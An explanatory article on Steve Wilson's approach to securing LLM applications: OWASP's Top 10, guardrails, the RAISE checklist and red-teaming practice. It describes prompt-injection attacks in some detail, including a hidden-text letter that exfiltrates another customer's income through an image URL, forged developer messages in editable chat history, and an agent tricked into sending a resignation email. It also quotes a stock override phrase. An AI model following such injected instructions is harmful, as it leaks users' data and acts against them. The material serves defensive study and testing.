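# Steve Wilson on red teaming and guardrails for LLM applications

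## Who Steve Wilson is and why he treats the model as untrusted

Steve Wilson is a software executive and author who works on the security of applications that use large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply alongside its own data, tools and interface. Customer-service chatbots are LLM applications, and so are agents, which use tools to take actions, often several in a row.

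In 2023 Wilson founded the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious security risks in such software, and he later wrote a book on what developers can do about them. Much of his advice on guardrails and red teaming follows from the premise that a team should not trust the model inside its own application. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, change or flag the model's input or output. Red teaming means attacking one's own system as an adversary would, to find security and safety failures.

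### From a ChatGPT draft to an OWASP project

Wilson started his first AI company in 1992, straight out of college, and tried to build neural networks on a Mac with eight megabytes of memory, as he recalled on Alice's podcast episode *Securing Agentic AI*. Then the web arrived, the company folded, and he went to Sun Microsystems to work on the programming language Java. He later worked at Oracle and Citrix. By early 2023 he was at Contrast Security, whose chief technology officer, Jeff Williams, had helped found the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on secure software. Williams wrote OWASP's first Top 10, for web applications, in 2001.

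ChatGPT produced most of the first draft of the Top 10 list for LLMs. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the second chapter of the O'Reilly book, Wilson describes collecting papers and blog posts, summarizing them with ChatGPT, and then asking it for a list in the format of OWASP's web list. He sent the result to Williams without saying where it came from, and Williams encouraged him to go on. For the published list, OWASP (2023) credits nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, who wrote up 43 candidate threats and voted them down to ten. Wilson gave the group six weeks because he expected government bodies to need a year or two. The list reflects what practitioners worried about rather than a count of actual incidents.

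It still spread quickly. In March 2025 OWASP (2025) renamed the effort the Gen AI Security Project, with the Top 10 as one initiative inside it, and promoted the project to flagship status, which few OWASP projects reach. By September 2026 OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, though joining a group there takes one click, so the number reflects interest more than work done.

An O'Reilly editor wrote to Wilson a few months after the launch, and his book, *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, came out in 2024. By then he was chief product officer at Exabeam, which sells intrusion-detection software; his title is now chief AI and product officer. Exabeam's own products run on LLMs, so he has to follow his own advice. He also has a commercial interest in AI security. In June 2026 Exabeam launched a product for checking AI agents before deployment and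 released Praxen, an open-source tool that scores agents against Wilson's own checklist, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026). In *The hardest AI security problems ...*, Constantin (2026) tells readers to keep in mind that Wilson co-led the latest OWASP list and works for a security company. That seems right, and it is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell a product in this market.

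Wilson called himself "the world's biggest AI maximalist" on Alice, though readers of the list tend to think he is cautious. He also said there that Exabeam had shipped its agents switched on by default, with access to customers' security data. He compares models to employees, who also fall for deception and leak data, but whom companies hire anyway and then supervise. In his view, companies can use models only if they treat them as untrusted.

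### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is the top entry on every edition of the list. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a username, directly into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as a command and may return every record it holds.

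Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the visitor's text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent fix, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the application has fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can make attacks harder by tagging the untrusted text or training the model to give the developer's text priority, but the model still receives everything in one sequence. David C concludes that there may never be a full fix.

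Wilson usually draws the contrast a little differently, saying that nobody can screen for prompt injection with a regular expression, a fixed pattern for matching text, as one might for SQL injection. That is true, but the NCSC makes a more basic point. Developers solved SQL injection by separating commands from data, not by screening, and LLMs offer no way to make that separation. Here at least, Wilson's claim does not depend on his employer's interests, since a government agency with no product to sell makes it in stronger terms.

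Prompt injection can be direct, where a user types hostile text into the chat, or indirect, where the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the application processes for someone else. In a conference talk, *Building Secure AI Agents*, Wilson (2025) illustrates the indirect form with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker sends a harmless-looking message that contains instructions for the assistant to collect files and send them elsewhere. When the user later asks for help with the inbox, the application puts the attacker's message into the prompt next to the user's request. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, the files leave through the user's own account, and the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

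Wilson said in that talk that versions of this attack had appeared several times, and that after each patch somebody found another way through. After the talk, on December 3, 2026, the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks of this type on Copilot, under the name ReLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the recipient did not have to open the email. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no customer who lost data. The weakness persists, but the harm so far is harder to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* makes the same observation about the 2026 list. Attackers may seldom try this, or victims may seldom notice, because an assistant that leaks files with its user's own permissions looks much like one working normally.

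### Between a confused deputy and a sleeper agent

Wilson sums this up in a rule that he repeats in nearly every talk. On the day the book came out, he said in *Red-Teaming And Safeguards For LLM Apps*, an episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ?, to treat an LLM as something "in between a confused deputy and an enemy sleeper agent".

In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them for the attacker. Copilot is one in the email example because it can open the user's files and the attacker can't. Wilson compares models of uncertain origin to sleeper agents, spies who live quietly among their targets until it is time to act. Companies ask him whether running a Chinese model such as DeepSeek on their own machines would be safer than sending data abroad, and he answers that they would be inviting the sleeper agent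 into the data center. A model is a file of billions of numbers, and no scanner can determine from them what the model will do in every situation.

The confused deputy and the sleeper agent are different dangers. A confused deputy does harm because of text an outsider has fed it, so a team could in principle protect itself by watching where text comes from. With a sleeper agent, the fault is in the model itself and could cause harm even on clean input. Wilson's case for the sleeper agent is weaker because it rests mainly on nobody being able to inspect a model, which isn't evidence that the model is hostile. His answer on DeepSeek also understates the benefit of self-hosting, which does keep the company's data in-house. The harm a hostile model could still do depends on which tools and network connections the company gives it.

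Both dangers lead to the same change in design. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Developers traditionally draw it around their own software, trusting the code inside and checking what comes in from outside. An LLM application passes outside text to the model, whose reply may then follow a stranger's instructions. Wilson told What's the BUZZ?, "By proxy, I have to stop trusting the LLM." The design therefore adds a second boundary around the model, inside the application, and treats the model's output with the same suspicion as outside input.

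In an example from OWASP's 2023 list, an application lets users ask questions in plain English, and the model turns each question into a database query. If the developer treats the model as part of the program, the application runs every query unchecked, and one of them could delete every table. A developer who treats the model as an "untrusted user", the list's phrase, checks each query as if an anonymous visitor had typed it and gives the model an account that cannot delete anything. This developer is applying zero trust to the model, which means that no component is trusted by default and every request is checked.

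David C relays a more precise rule for the confused deputy problem, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's files, and the Copilot attack would fail however persuasive the message was. The assistant would also be less convenient, because people are paying for one that can read a client's email and also look up the contract it mentions.

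### The six steps of RAISE

The last chapter of Wilson's book turns the premise into a checklist called RAISE, for Responsible AI Software Engineering. Praxen's *The RAISE Framework* gives the six steps in a version for agents:

1. Limit your domain. Give the application a narrow purpose, and only the tools that purpose needs.
2. Balance your knowledge base. Decide which data the model should see, and check outside material such as web pages before it enters the prompt.
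3. Implement zero trust. Check what goes into the model and what comes out, and require approval before it does anything destructive.
4. Manage your supply chain. Know where the models, plugins and software libraries come from, and review new ones before letting them in.
5. Build an AI red team. Attack the application repeatedly, and change the design in response to what the attacks turn up.
6. Monitor continuously. Log the application's actions in enough detail to reconstruct an incident, and make sure somebody is watching the logs.

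### Limiting the domain

Wilson sees the first step as more product management than engineering, because it consists of deciding what the application is for. His example on What's the BUZZ? is an assistant that helps people with tax calculations. Its developers could write a deny list of topics it must not discuss, such as medical advice, weapons, and the company's competitors, but the list would never be complete, and the assistant could still discuss anything they left out. Or they could write an allow list with a single entry, questions directly about taxes, and have the assistant decline everything else, including topics nobody thought of.

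It is also cheap, because one sentence of guidance adds almost nothing to the computing bill, whereas checking and regenerating answers can mean running a model several times. OpenAI cannot use this approach with ChatGPT. Nearly any subject is legitimate there, so the company has to list the exceptions, and people keep finding ways around them. A tax firm has no reason to take on the same problem.

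This is hard to fault as a point about counting, but the rule is vulnerable if it is kept in the prompt. Wilson speaks of building guidance into the bot that tells it not to answer other questions, and the natural way to do that is to add a line to the developer's prompt. That line is then in the same run of tokens as everything the user types or uploads, so a prompt injection can override it like any other instruction. On Alice, Wilson named following instructions as one of the things models are terrible at, right after arithmetic. The Praxen version of the step therefore calls for enforcement in code as well as in the prompt, and checks for agents that are described as specialists but have a generalist's tools.

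Some of the tax assistant's limits are easy to enforce in code. The application can fetch only the signed-in customer's tax return, omit tools for sending email or browsing the web, and leave arithmetic to ordinary tax software, since language models are bad at it. These limits hold whatever the model outputs. The rule restricting the assistant to tax questions is much harder to enforce this way. Whether a customer can deduct the cost of a guard dog is a tax question, but a request for an angry letter to the tax office may or may not be, and no simple program can sort such cases. The team would need a classifier, quite possibly another language model, which would have its own weaknesses.

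A bot can also stay on topic and still be unsafe. Wilson likes to tell the story of a California car dealer's chatbot that users talked into offering a car for a dollar. In ITSPmagazine's episode on *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, he uses it to show why a bot needs guardrails that keep it to its purpose. But a dealer's chatbot is supposed to discuss car prices, so no list of permitted topics would have caught the offer. Code that took prices from the dealer's stock system and gave the bot no way to make its own offers would have prevented it. The same applies to Copilot, which is supposed to read email.

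Wilson's own evidence for limiting what an LLM application does comes from Exabeam, which launched its assistant with a few valuable, low-risk uses and held others back. He told ITSPmagazine that users reported working two or three times faster. This shows that a restricted product can still be useful, but Wilson doesn't compare its resistance to attack with that of a general one. David C of the NCSC offers better support for limits, advising a focus on safeguards that do not rely on an LLM and that constrain what the system can do.

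For the tax assistant, that suggests sorting the rules by what happens when one is broken. If a user talks the assistant into writing a poem, the firm loses a fraction of a cent and is perhaps embarrassed, so an instruction in the prompt is enough protection. If the assistant can open other customers' returns or file one with the tax office, the limits on those actions belong in code.

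## Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model

The code limits what the tax assistant can reach, but the assistant still has to read text from strangers and write replies to customers. Guardrails check the text before the model reads it and the replies before customers see them.

Suppose a customer uploads a letter from an employer and asks whether the moving costs in it are deductible. An input guardrail first scores both the question and the letter for signs of prompt injection. The letter needs checking as much as the question because it could carry an indirect injection. If the score is over a threshold set by the developers, the application can refuse the request, cut the suspicious passage, or continue and record a warning. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and an output guardrail checks it before the customer sees anything. If the reply contains somebody's card number, the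 application might mask the digits or withhold the reply.

### Wilson's choices on each side of the model

Wilson said on What's the BUZZ? that developers worried about prompt injection tend to think first of putting a filter in front of the model. He considers that "an incredibly hard problem" and advises most teams to use a guardrails framework, a package of ready-made checks, instead of building their own. Nvidia and Meta give theirs away, and startups such as Lasso Security sell them. He would not assign a company's own data scientists to the job, since specialists at Nvidia and Meta are already doing it. Several founders of the early guardrail companies had worked on the first Top 10 with him, he said on Alice, and have since sold those companies to larger security firms.

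The advice makes sense for a tax firm, which will see too few attacks to build a good detector from them. But attackers can also download a free detector and test wordings on their own copy until one gets a low score. Dev Nag, who runs a chatbot company, similarly told ReversingLabs that displaying a guardrail's scores helps defenders understand the filter but also helps attackers learn how to stay under its threshold.

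Wilson puts "a lot more effort" into checking what comes out of the model than what goes in, because the output check is easier to build. His examples are card numbers, social security numbers, and program code from an application that has no reason to write any. A payment card number has a known range of lengths, and its last digit is computed from the others, so a few lines of ordinary code can find sixteen digits in a row and test whether they could be a real card number. A random number passes this test one time in ten. Hostile intent is harder to detect because it has no fixed format. For example, a sentence telling people to reset their password at a certain address is an attack in a stranger's email but routine in a notice from the IT department.

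Even US social security numbers, an easy case, take some thought to filter. They have nine digits and no check digit, so an order number can look just like one. A tax assistant also has good reason to print them, because they appear on tax returns, so a filter that blocked them all would break the product. The application would have to look up the signed-in customer's own number, and those of any dependents on the return, and block the rest. The check therefore needs access to customer records as well as to the reply.

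### The Las Vegas demonstration

In his 2025 talk in Las Vegas, Wilson demonstrated an input guardrail using a prompt injection detector from one of Meta's free frameworks. The detector rated a prompt about the weather 0.0% risky. A second prompt, which asked the model to tell the user to visit a website and reset their password, scored 97%.

He then told the audience that this had not solved the problem. Attackers write in other languages, character encodings, or emojis, and a filter that looks for a fixed phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" will catch almost none of it. Melody Kaufmann, an O'Reilly instructor, told ReversingLabs that the same contest occurs in online games, where players respell banned words, developers add more filters, and the players adapt again. A detector that uses a language model handles rewording better than a list of phrases, but Wilson expects it to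 fail too. He still recommends installing one as part of defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still stop the attack.

The demonstration shows what a detector does but very little about how well it works. Two prompts at opposite extremes are easy to tell apart, and the hard cases are in the middle. At a company whose help-desk bot sends people to a password page, the 97% result could be a false alarm. A detection rate also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocks one technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had led the US government to put export controls on the model, so Anthropic knew exactly what to look for. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would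 block a technique nobody has seen yet.

Checking takes time, too. Wilson said in Las Vegas that some detectors are "actually pretty good", but those run on large language models and may take longer to check a prompt than the application takes to answer it. Chat applications usually display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but if a guardrail has to check the complete reply, the customer sees nothing until the model has finished. One way to limit these delays is to run fast pattern checks on everything and save the slow detector for documents from outside, or for requests that could lead to something expensive.

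Wilson built Chat Playground, a free browser-based project, for developers who want a feel for these trade-offs. It has deliberately vulnerable bots, one of which swears at the user, and guardrails that the user can switch on and off during a conversation to see what each one catches and how long it takes. The accompanying *Steve's Chat Playground Lab Book* has 17 exercises, many of them for people who don't write software. Nag told ReversingLabs that the tool is most useful for executives, who understand the problem once they have watched a bot break in 30 seconds.

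### Turtles all the way down

On Alice in early 2026, Wilson made a more basic objection to using AI to secure AI. He calls it the "turtles all the way down problem", after the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on without end. His argument has four steps:

1. Fixed patterns cannot catch prompt injection, so a screen has to process language.
2. The best tool for that is a large language model, so the team will probably use one.
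3. Large language models are vulnerable to prompt injection.
4. The screen is therefore vulnerable as well, and so is any further model that checks the screen.

Stacking such models and hoping, he says, does not solve the problem.

He is right if solving it means a guarantee. But the argument equates the detector's weakness with the assistant's. A detector that only returns a score has no tools, so an attacker who fools it gets only a wrong score, whereas one who fools the assistant gets whatever its tools can do. The attacker also has to fool both with the same message. Text that gets the assistant to forward a file doesn't automatically get a low score from the detector, and changing the text to lower the score may stop it from working on the assistant. A second model therefore helps more when the two tend to make different mistakes.

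Suppose, as an invented example, that the input check misses 5% of attacks and the output check misses 20%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 get past the input check. If the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, the output check misses a fifth of those 50, so 10 attacks (1%) succeed. If those 50 are the kind of attack the output check also misses, all 50 (5%) succeed and the output check adds nothing. The team can't tell which case applies from the checks' separate accuracy figures, so it has to run the same attacks through both checks together.

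Two detectors built on similar models with similar training data are probably nearer the 5% case. Wilson's recommendation avoids some of this problem because it pairs a language-based check on the input with pattern checks on the output. An attack written in Japanese may slip past a detector trained mostly on English, but a pattern check can still catch a sixteen-digit card number in the reply. The turtles argument is therefore a better reason to combine different kinds of checks than to stop using language models as one of them.

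### The price of false alarms

A guardrail can also fail by blocking innocent users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an application receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It will catch 9 or 10 attacks but also flag about 100 harmless prompts, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

Even a good detector like this one raises many false alarms when attacks are rare, and the ratio of false alarms to real attacks gets worse as attacks become rarer. If the application blocks everything the detector flags, it turns away about 100 customers to stop 10 attackers. If it sends the flagged prompts to a person, that person has to read about 110 of them to find 9 or 10 attacks, and will probably start skimming. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so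 where the developers should set it depends on how much harm an attack could do.

Anthropic's recent models show how much safeguards can lower a model's performance, though these safeguards are classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work rather than prompt injection. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic offers the less restricted Mythos to vetted organizations. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and writes that the safeguards caused the drop on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the two models, acknowledges that the classifiers "will continue to block some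 benign or borderline uses", though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

Users may not be able to tell that a guardrail has stepped in. In July 2026, paddo recounts, people complained that Fable 5 had become less capable, but an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model had not changed. A classifier had been passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Such a fallback is more polite than a refusal, but attackers can target the second model too. In Anthropic's attack tests of the later version, paddo reports, every successful attack was on the fallback model. A team that sends suspicious requests to a second model should test that model at least as hard as the main one.

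### What the laboratories say and measure

Wilson said on Alice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have "all come out and said" that prompt injection is endemic to the way these systems work. He didn't cite a particular statement, but he is right about OpenAI. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about the agent in its web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company expects to keep reducing the risk.

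Anthropic's published attack success rates show that the problem persists but has shrunk quickly. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

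Those figures also suggest that failures cluster. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The model must have failed easily in some situations and almost never in others. The figures come from repeated attempts against one model, so they don't prove that two different checks would fail together, but they make it harder to assume that the checks would fail independently.

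*Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.43% for a single attempt on the computer-use test, down from 17.8% two months earlier. In a web-browsing test, attackers succeeded in 1 of 148 environments, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6. They succeeded in none once Anthropic added its safeguards, though with only 148 environments, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. On a separate benchmark of indirect injection, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and about 5% with a hundred.

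In the browsing test, nearly all of the improvement came from the model itself, since the safeguards had only one breach left to stop. For a team building an application, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice of guardrail. The results also count against Wilson's 2025 claim, reported in the episode notes of O'Reilly's *Securing AI with Steve Wilson*, that the smarter models get, "the more problems they have with prompt injection", because Anthropic's more capable model had far fewer. His statement in Las Vegas later that year holds up better. He said the problem had eased over two years but was no closer to a full solution.

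Later reports continue the trend. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. The company still tests for indirect injection, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section to it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the November card.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, on its own models and with its own safeguards, so a tax firm can learn little from them about the free detector it might download. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, a 2025 academic tutorial by researchers outside Anthropic, states that enforcing robust guardrails "remains a challenge" and that sophisticated inputs can defeat systems that withstand simple attacks. The firm would be safer measuring the detector on its own traffic, with some attacks mixed in, than relying on any vendor's figure.

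### What output checks miss

In the O'Reilly episode, Wilson recommends putting guardrails on the input, assuming they will fail, and adding guardrails on the output to detect data that should not leave. His last piece of advice there is to keep unsafe data away from the model altogether, which is necessary because an output check works well only for secrets with a recognizable form. A pattern check can catch the tax assistant printing another customer's social security number, but not writing that the customer's neighbor earned a little over ninety thousand dollars last year and is behind on her payments. The same goes for a planned merger or a medical diagnosis. A language model could look for such disclosures, but it would need information about which facts are secret and from whom, and the turtles argument would then apply to the output check as well.

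Casey Bleeker, who runs the AI security company SurePath AI, told ReversingLabs that regular expressions and guardrails inside the model can be "Band-Aids" over larger risks, and that companies should enforce access rules outside the model, based on who the user is. He claims that doing this, and classifying requests separately from the model, nearly eliminates many of the risks on the OWASP list. Bleeker sells these controls, and his claim is too strong for prompt injection. Identity rules would keep the tax assistant from opening the neighbor's return, which is better than trying to catch the leak afterwards. But they would not have stopped the Copilot attack, in which the assistant used permissions the user had.

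Agents can also do harm without printing anything suspicious. In an example from OpenAI's testing of its Atlas browser agent, an attacker's email in the user's inbox contained instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

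An output guardrail that inspected only the agent's chat replies would have missed this, because the damage was in an email that the agent sent through a tool. The developers should extend the guardrail to every message and command the agent issues. But a resignation letter contains no card number or code for a filter to catch, and people sometimes ask an assistant to write one. The only thing wrong with this letter was that the user hadn't asked for it, and a filter can't detect that from the letter alone.

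## Red teaming an LLM application

A team can find out which of these failures its application is prone to by attacking it before anyone else does. In his checklist, Wilson assigns this job to an AI red team.

### Wider than a penetration test

Companies have long paid people to attack their software, mostly in penetration tests, which are bounded searches for technical weaknesses such as a flaw in the code or a badly configured server. On What's the BUZZ?, Wilson called AI red teaming a variant of this with a broader target. The testers examine the whole application instead of working through known types of flaw, and they look at safety as well as security, including harm to users when nobody has broken in.

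OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has a good example of a safety failure. When a group testing a carmaker's Japanese chatbot asked it in English about the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries. Japan's limit is well below the American one, so a driver who relied on that answer could have broken the law. There was no attacker and no flaw in the code, and a penetration tester would have had little reason to ask that question.

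Testers also have to allow for chance. Ordinary software should give the same output for the same input, so a test either passes or fails. Wilson told ITSPmagazine that an LLM doesn't always answer the same question the same way, and that the answer may depend on whether the question comes first or third in a conversation. One failed attempt therefore doesn't show that an attack won't work. An attack that works one time in five has an 80% chance of failing on a single try, but only about a 4% chance of failing 15 times in a row. OWASP recommends repeating each hostile prompt and flagging it as a possible vulnerability even if it succeeds only after 15 attempts.

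The term "AI red teaming" is broad, which causes some confusion. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists three separate strategies: penetration tests, checks that the model still performs as specified, and attacks on the model. A company that orders "AI red teaming" should write down which of these it expects.

### Who should do the attacking

Wilson would start with the application security team, the people who check a company's own software for flaws and often run its penetration tests. They know how to attack software and are learning about AI, whereas people with an AI background often have little security experience. Some security teams are uncomfortable when colleagues ask them to test a chatbot for safety, he said, because nobody had asked them before, but they are usually the best people the company has for the job.

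Wilson considers data scientists the furthest from red teaming. Exabeam's data scientists had spent ten years building models to analyze security data, but had little to do with adding the company's assistant based on Google's Gemini. That job was mostly writing prompts and fetching the right data. One company's experience, more with building an assistant than attacking one, is weak evidence for keeping data scientists off a red team, but it does suggest that they shouldn't lead one by default.

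Security staff also have gaps in their knowledge. A penetration tester can show that the tax assistant leaks a customer's return but may not notice when it recommends a deduction that no longer exists. OWASP advises combining AI engineers and security experts with specialists in ethics or compliance, and consulting people who know the application's subject. The tax firm could have an accountant work with its red team for a few days.

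The first attacks on an LLM application may need little skill, as Exabeam's early product shows. By Wilson's account, customers in an early-access program already had the assistant and liked it when he asked the engineers what guardrails it had. Even with basic red teaming, he said, it was "very easy to trip it up". He didn't say what broke, but a vendor has little reason to invent a story like that. He told ITSPmagazine that security work should start at the product-planning stage, and Exabeam's experience is a decent argument for that.

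Wilson recommends Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, to people who have never attacked a model. Players try to talk a chatbot into giving away a password, which is legal because Lakera invites them to do it. Players mostly learn persuasion and don't practice attacking an application through an uploaded document or a tool.

Companies can also hire outsiders. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which a company pays people who find a way into its application and explain how they did it. Wilson said HackerOne had a million hackers under contract and had added AI red teaming. A small in-house team can't match that range of people, but if no reports arrive, the company can't tell whether its application is strong or the hackers were working on other targets. Wilson isn't a neutral party here, since OWASP's guide lists HackerOne, Lakera and Exabeam among the supporters of the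 project he founded.

Many buyers can't tell whether a vendor tests how a system behaves in real use or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). OWASP has published criteria for telling the two apart, for both simple chatbots and agents with tools. The tax firm could start by asking vendors whether they plan to upload documents and whether they want logins for two different customers, since a vendor who asks only for the chat window's address will probably test nothing else.

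### OWASP's procedure

Wilson's interviews contain little on how to run a red teaming exercise from start to finish. The OWASP guide covers this, though OWASP calls the guide a "high-level, introductory primer". Wilson was one of its four reviewers, and 27 other people are credited as contributors, so the procedure comes from his project but isn't his own method.

The team first decides what to test, putting applications that handle sensitive data or can trigger business actions ahead of, say, a program that sorts text into categories. It then works out who might attack and how, and sets rules on what the testers may touch, which data they may use, and whom they should call if they find something dangerous. It also decides how much to tell the testers beforehand. For an application that is deeply tied into the business, OWASP thinks testers may learn more if they start with some inside knowledge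 or access than if they start with none.

The testing has four phases, illustrated here with the tax assistant:

1. Model. Testers question the model by itself, looking for bias, harmful content and ways around its built-in defenses. They might describe the same finances in several dialects of English and compare the advice.
2. Implementation. They attack the prompts, the guardrails, and the documents the application fetches for the model. For example, they could plant a false tax rule in the firm's help pages.
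3. System. They attack the remaining software, such as databases, logins and code libraries, and its connections to the model.
4. Runtime. They study what happens when people and other programs act on the output. An accountant who has approved 50 good drafts may sign the next one unread.

OWASP expects teams to spread this work over the application's life. The checklists for the four phases contain more than 200 items, including one on whether a machine's power consumption leaks information. A tax firm that rents its model over the internet can skip that item. It should probably spend most of its time on implementation and system testing, because those phases cover the parts it built or chose to connect.

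For each finding, the testers record the attack, the evidence, the likely impact, a severity rating from low to critical, and a recommended fix. They review the report with the people responsible, correct it where necessary, and hand over the risks to be fixed. After the fixes are made, they test again and write a second report. A busy team will be tempted to skip the second test because everyone thinks the problem is already fixed.

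### A bank's chatbot

The worst flaw in an LLM application may be outside the model. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe how Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a banking chatbot before its launch. The testers found an exposed connection to the bank's systems that was vulnerable to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. They could use this flaw to control the database server remotely without manipulating the model.

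The testers found another vulnerability in how the application handled chat history. A model doesn't remember earlier messages by itself, so the application has to resend the conversation with each new message. This application accepted the history from the user's side, where the user could edit it. The testers added messages that appeared to come from the developer. The model treated them as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorized changes to accounts.

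Daniels and Muneer recommend cryptographically signing the conversation history, so that the server can detect any edit, and discarding developer messages sent from the user's side. These fixes work even if the model is easy to fool.

Mandiant sells such tests and chose which case to publish, so the example doesn't show how common these flaws are. But it complicates Wilson's contrast between AI red teaming and traditional testing. He said on What's the BUZZ? that with AI red teaming "you're not probing it looking for traditional attacks", and at this bank a traditional attack gave the testers control of a server. A team that took him literally and tried only clever prompts would have missed both flaws. His staffing advice holds up better, since application security teams have been finding SQL injection for more than 20 years.

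### From a leak to a repeat test

A finding is useful only if the team changes something because of it. In a hypothetical case, the tax firm's testers write a letter that appears to come from an employer. In white text on the white page, they tell the assistant to look up another customer's income and put the figure into an image's web address. A tester then uploads the letter and asks the assistant about moving costs.

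In 6 of 20 tries, the assistant looks up the other customer, whom the testers invented, and includes the image in its reply. The tester's browser then requests the image from a server the testers control, and the request contains the income figure. A real attacker could collect the figure the same way after mailing the letter to an unsuspecting customer.

The quickest repair is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in letters. That might lower the attack's success rate from 30% to 5%. Twenty new tries would then all fail about 36% of the time, and the firm could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had closed the leak.

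The testers go through the logs and find two causes in the firm's own code. The lookup tool accepts any customer's name, and the chat window displays images from any address. Wilson covers both in his 2024 slides for OWASP. He advises assuming that users can reach any backend data the AI can reach, and filtering replies for formatting that sends data out.

The developers first restrict the assistant's access. They remove the name field from the lookup tool so that the application always passes the signed-in customer's identity, and they set the database to refuse requests for anyone else's return. The assistant still has to read the customer's own return, so an attacker could still use a letter to steal the income figure from it. The developers therefore add an output check that removes images and links to addresses outside the firm's website.

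Then the testers repeat the attack. They upload the original letter, translations of it, and a version that asks for a link instead of an image. They also ask ordinary questions about last year's taxes to check that the assistant still works. Finally, they bypass the model and use the assistant's account to request the other customer's return directly from the database.

The database should refuse that request every time. This is an ordinary software test with one right answer, so it doesn't take hundreds of tries as the letter attacks do. The model may still follow the letter's instructions sometimes, but it can no longer open the other customer's return.

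### What a clean result means

Testers can't replace every attack with a test like that, and where success depends on the model's response, they have to work with probabilities. Suppose they make 300 attempts of one kind and all fail (these figures are also invented). If such attempts succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

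An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker can make that many with a script. To bring the limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row.

The result also applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. If they uploaded the same letter 300 times, they learned a lot about that letter but very little about others. If all their attacks were in English, they don't know how often attacks in Japanese would succeed. Real attackers also change their approach when something fails, so their ten-thousandth attempt may look nothing like the first 300.

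*AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares red teaming to testing security at a bank. Testers need lockpicks to try the doors, but carrying them may make employees suspicious and spoil a test of whether the staff can be tricked. If the bank chooses tools that don't match its real priorities, it may get a false sense of security. A tax firm whose main danger is a letter could get the same false sense of security from buying a thousand jailbreak prompts.

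Even a good result goes out of date. The firm may switch to a newer model, reword the prompt or give the assistant another tool, and any of these changes could reopen an old vulnerability or create a new one. OWASP mentions a master's thesis in which a model became more factual but less emotionally intelligent after someone connected it to a collection of documents, even though nobody had changed the model itself.

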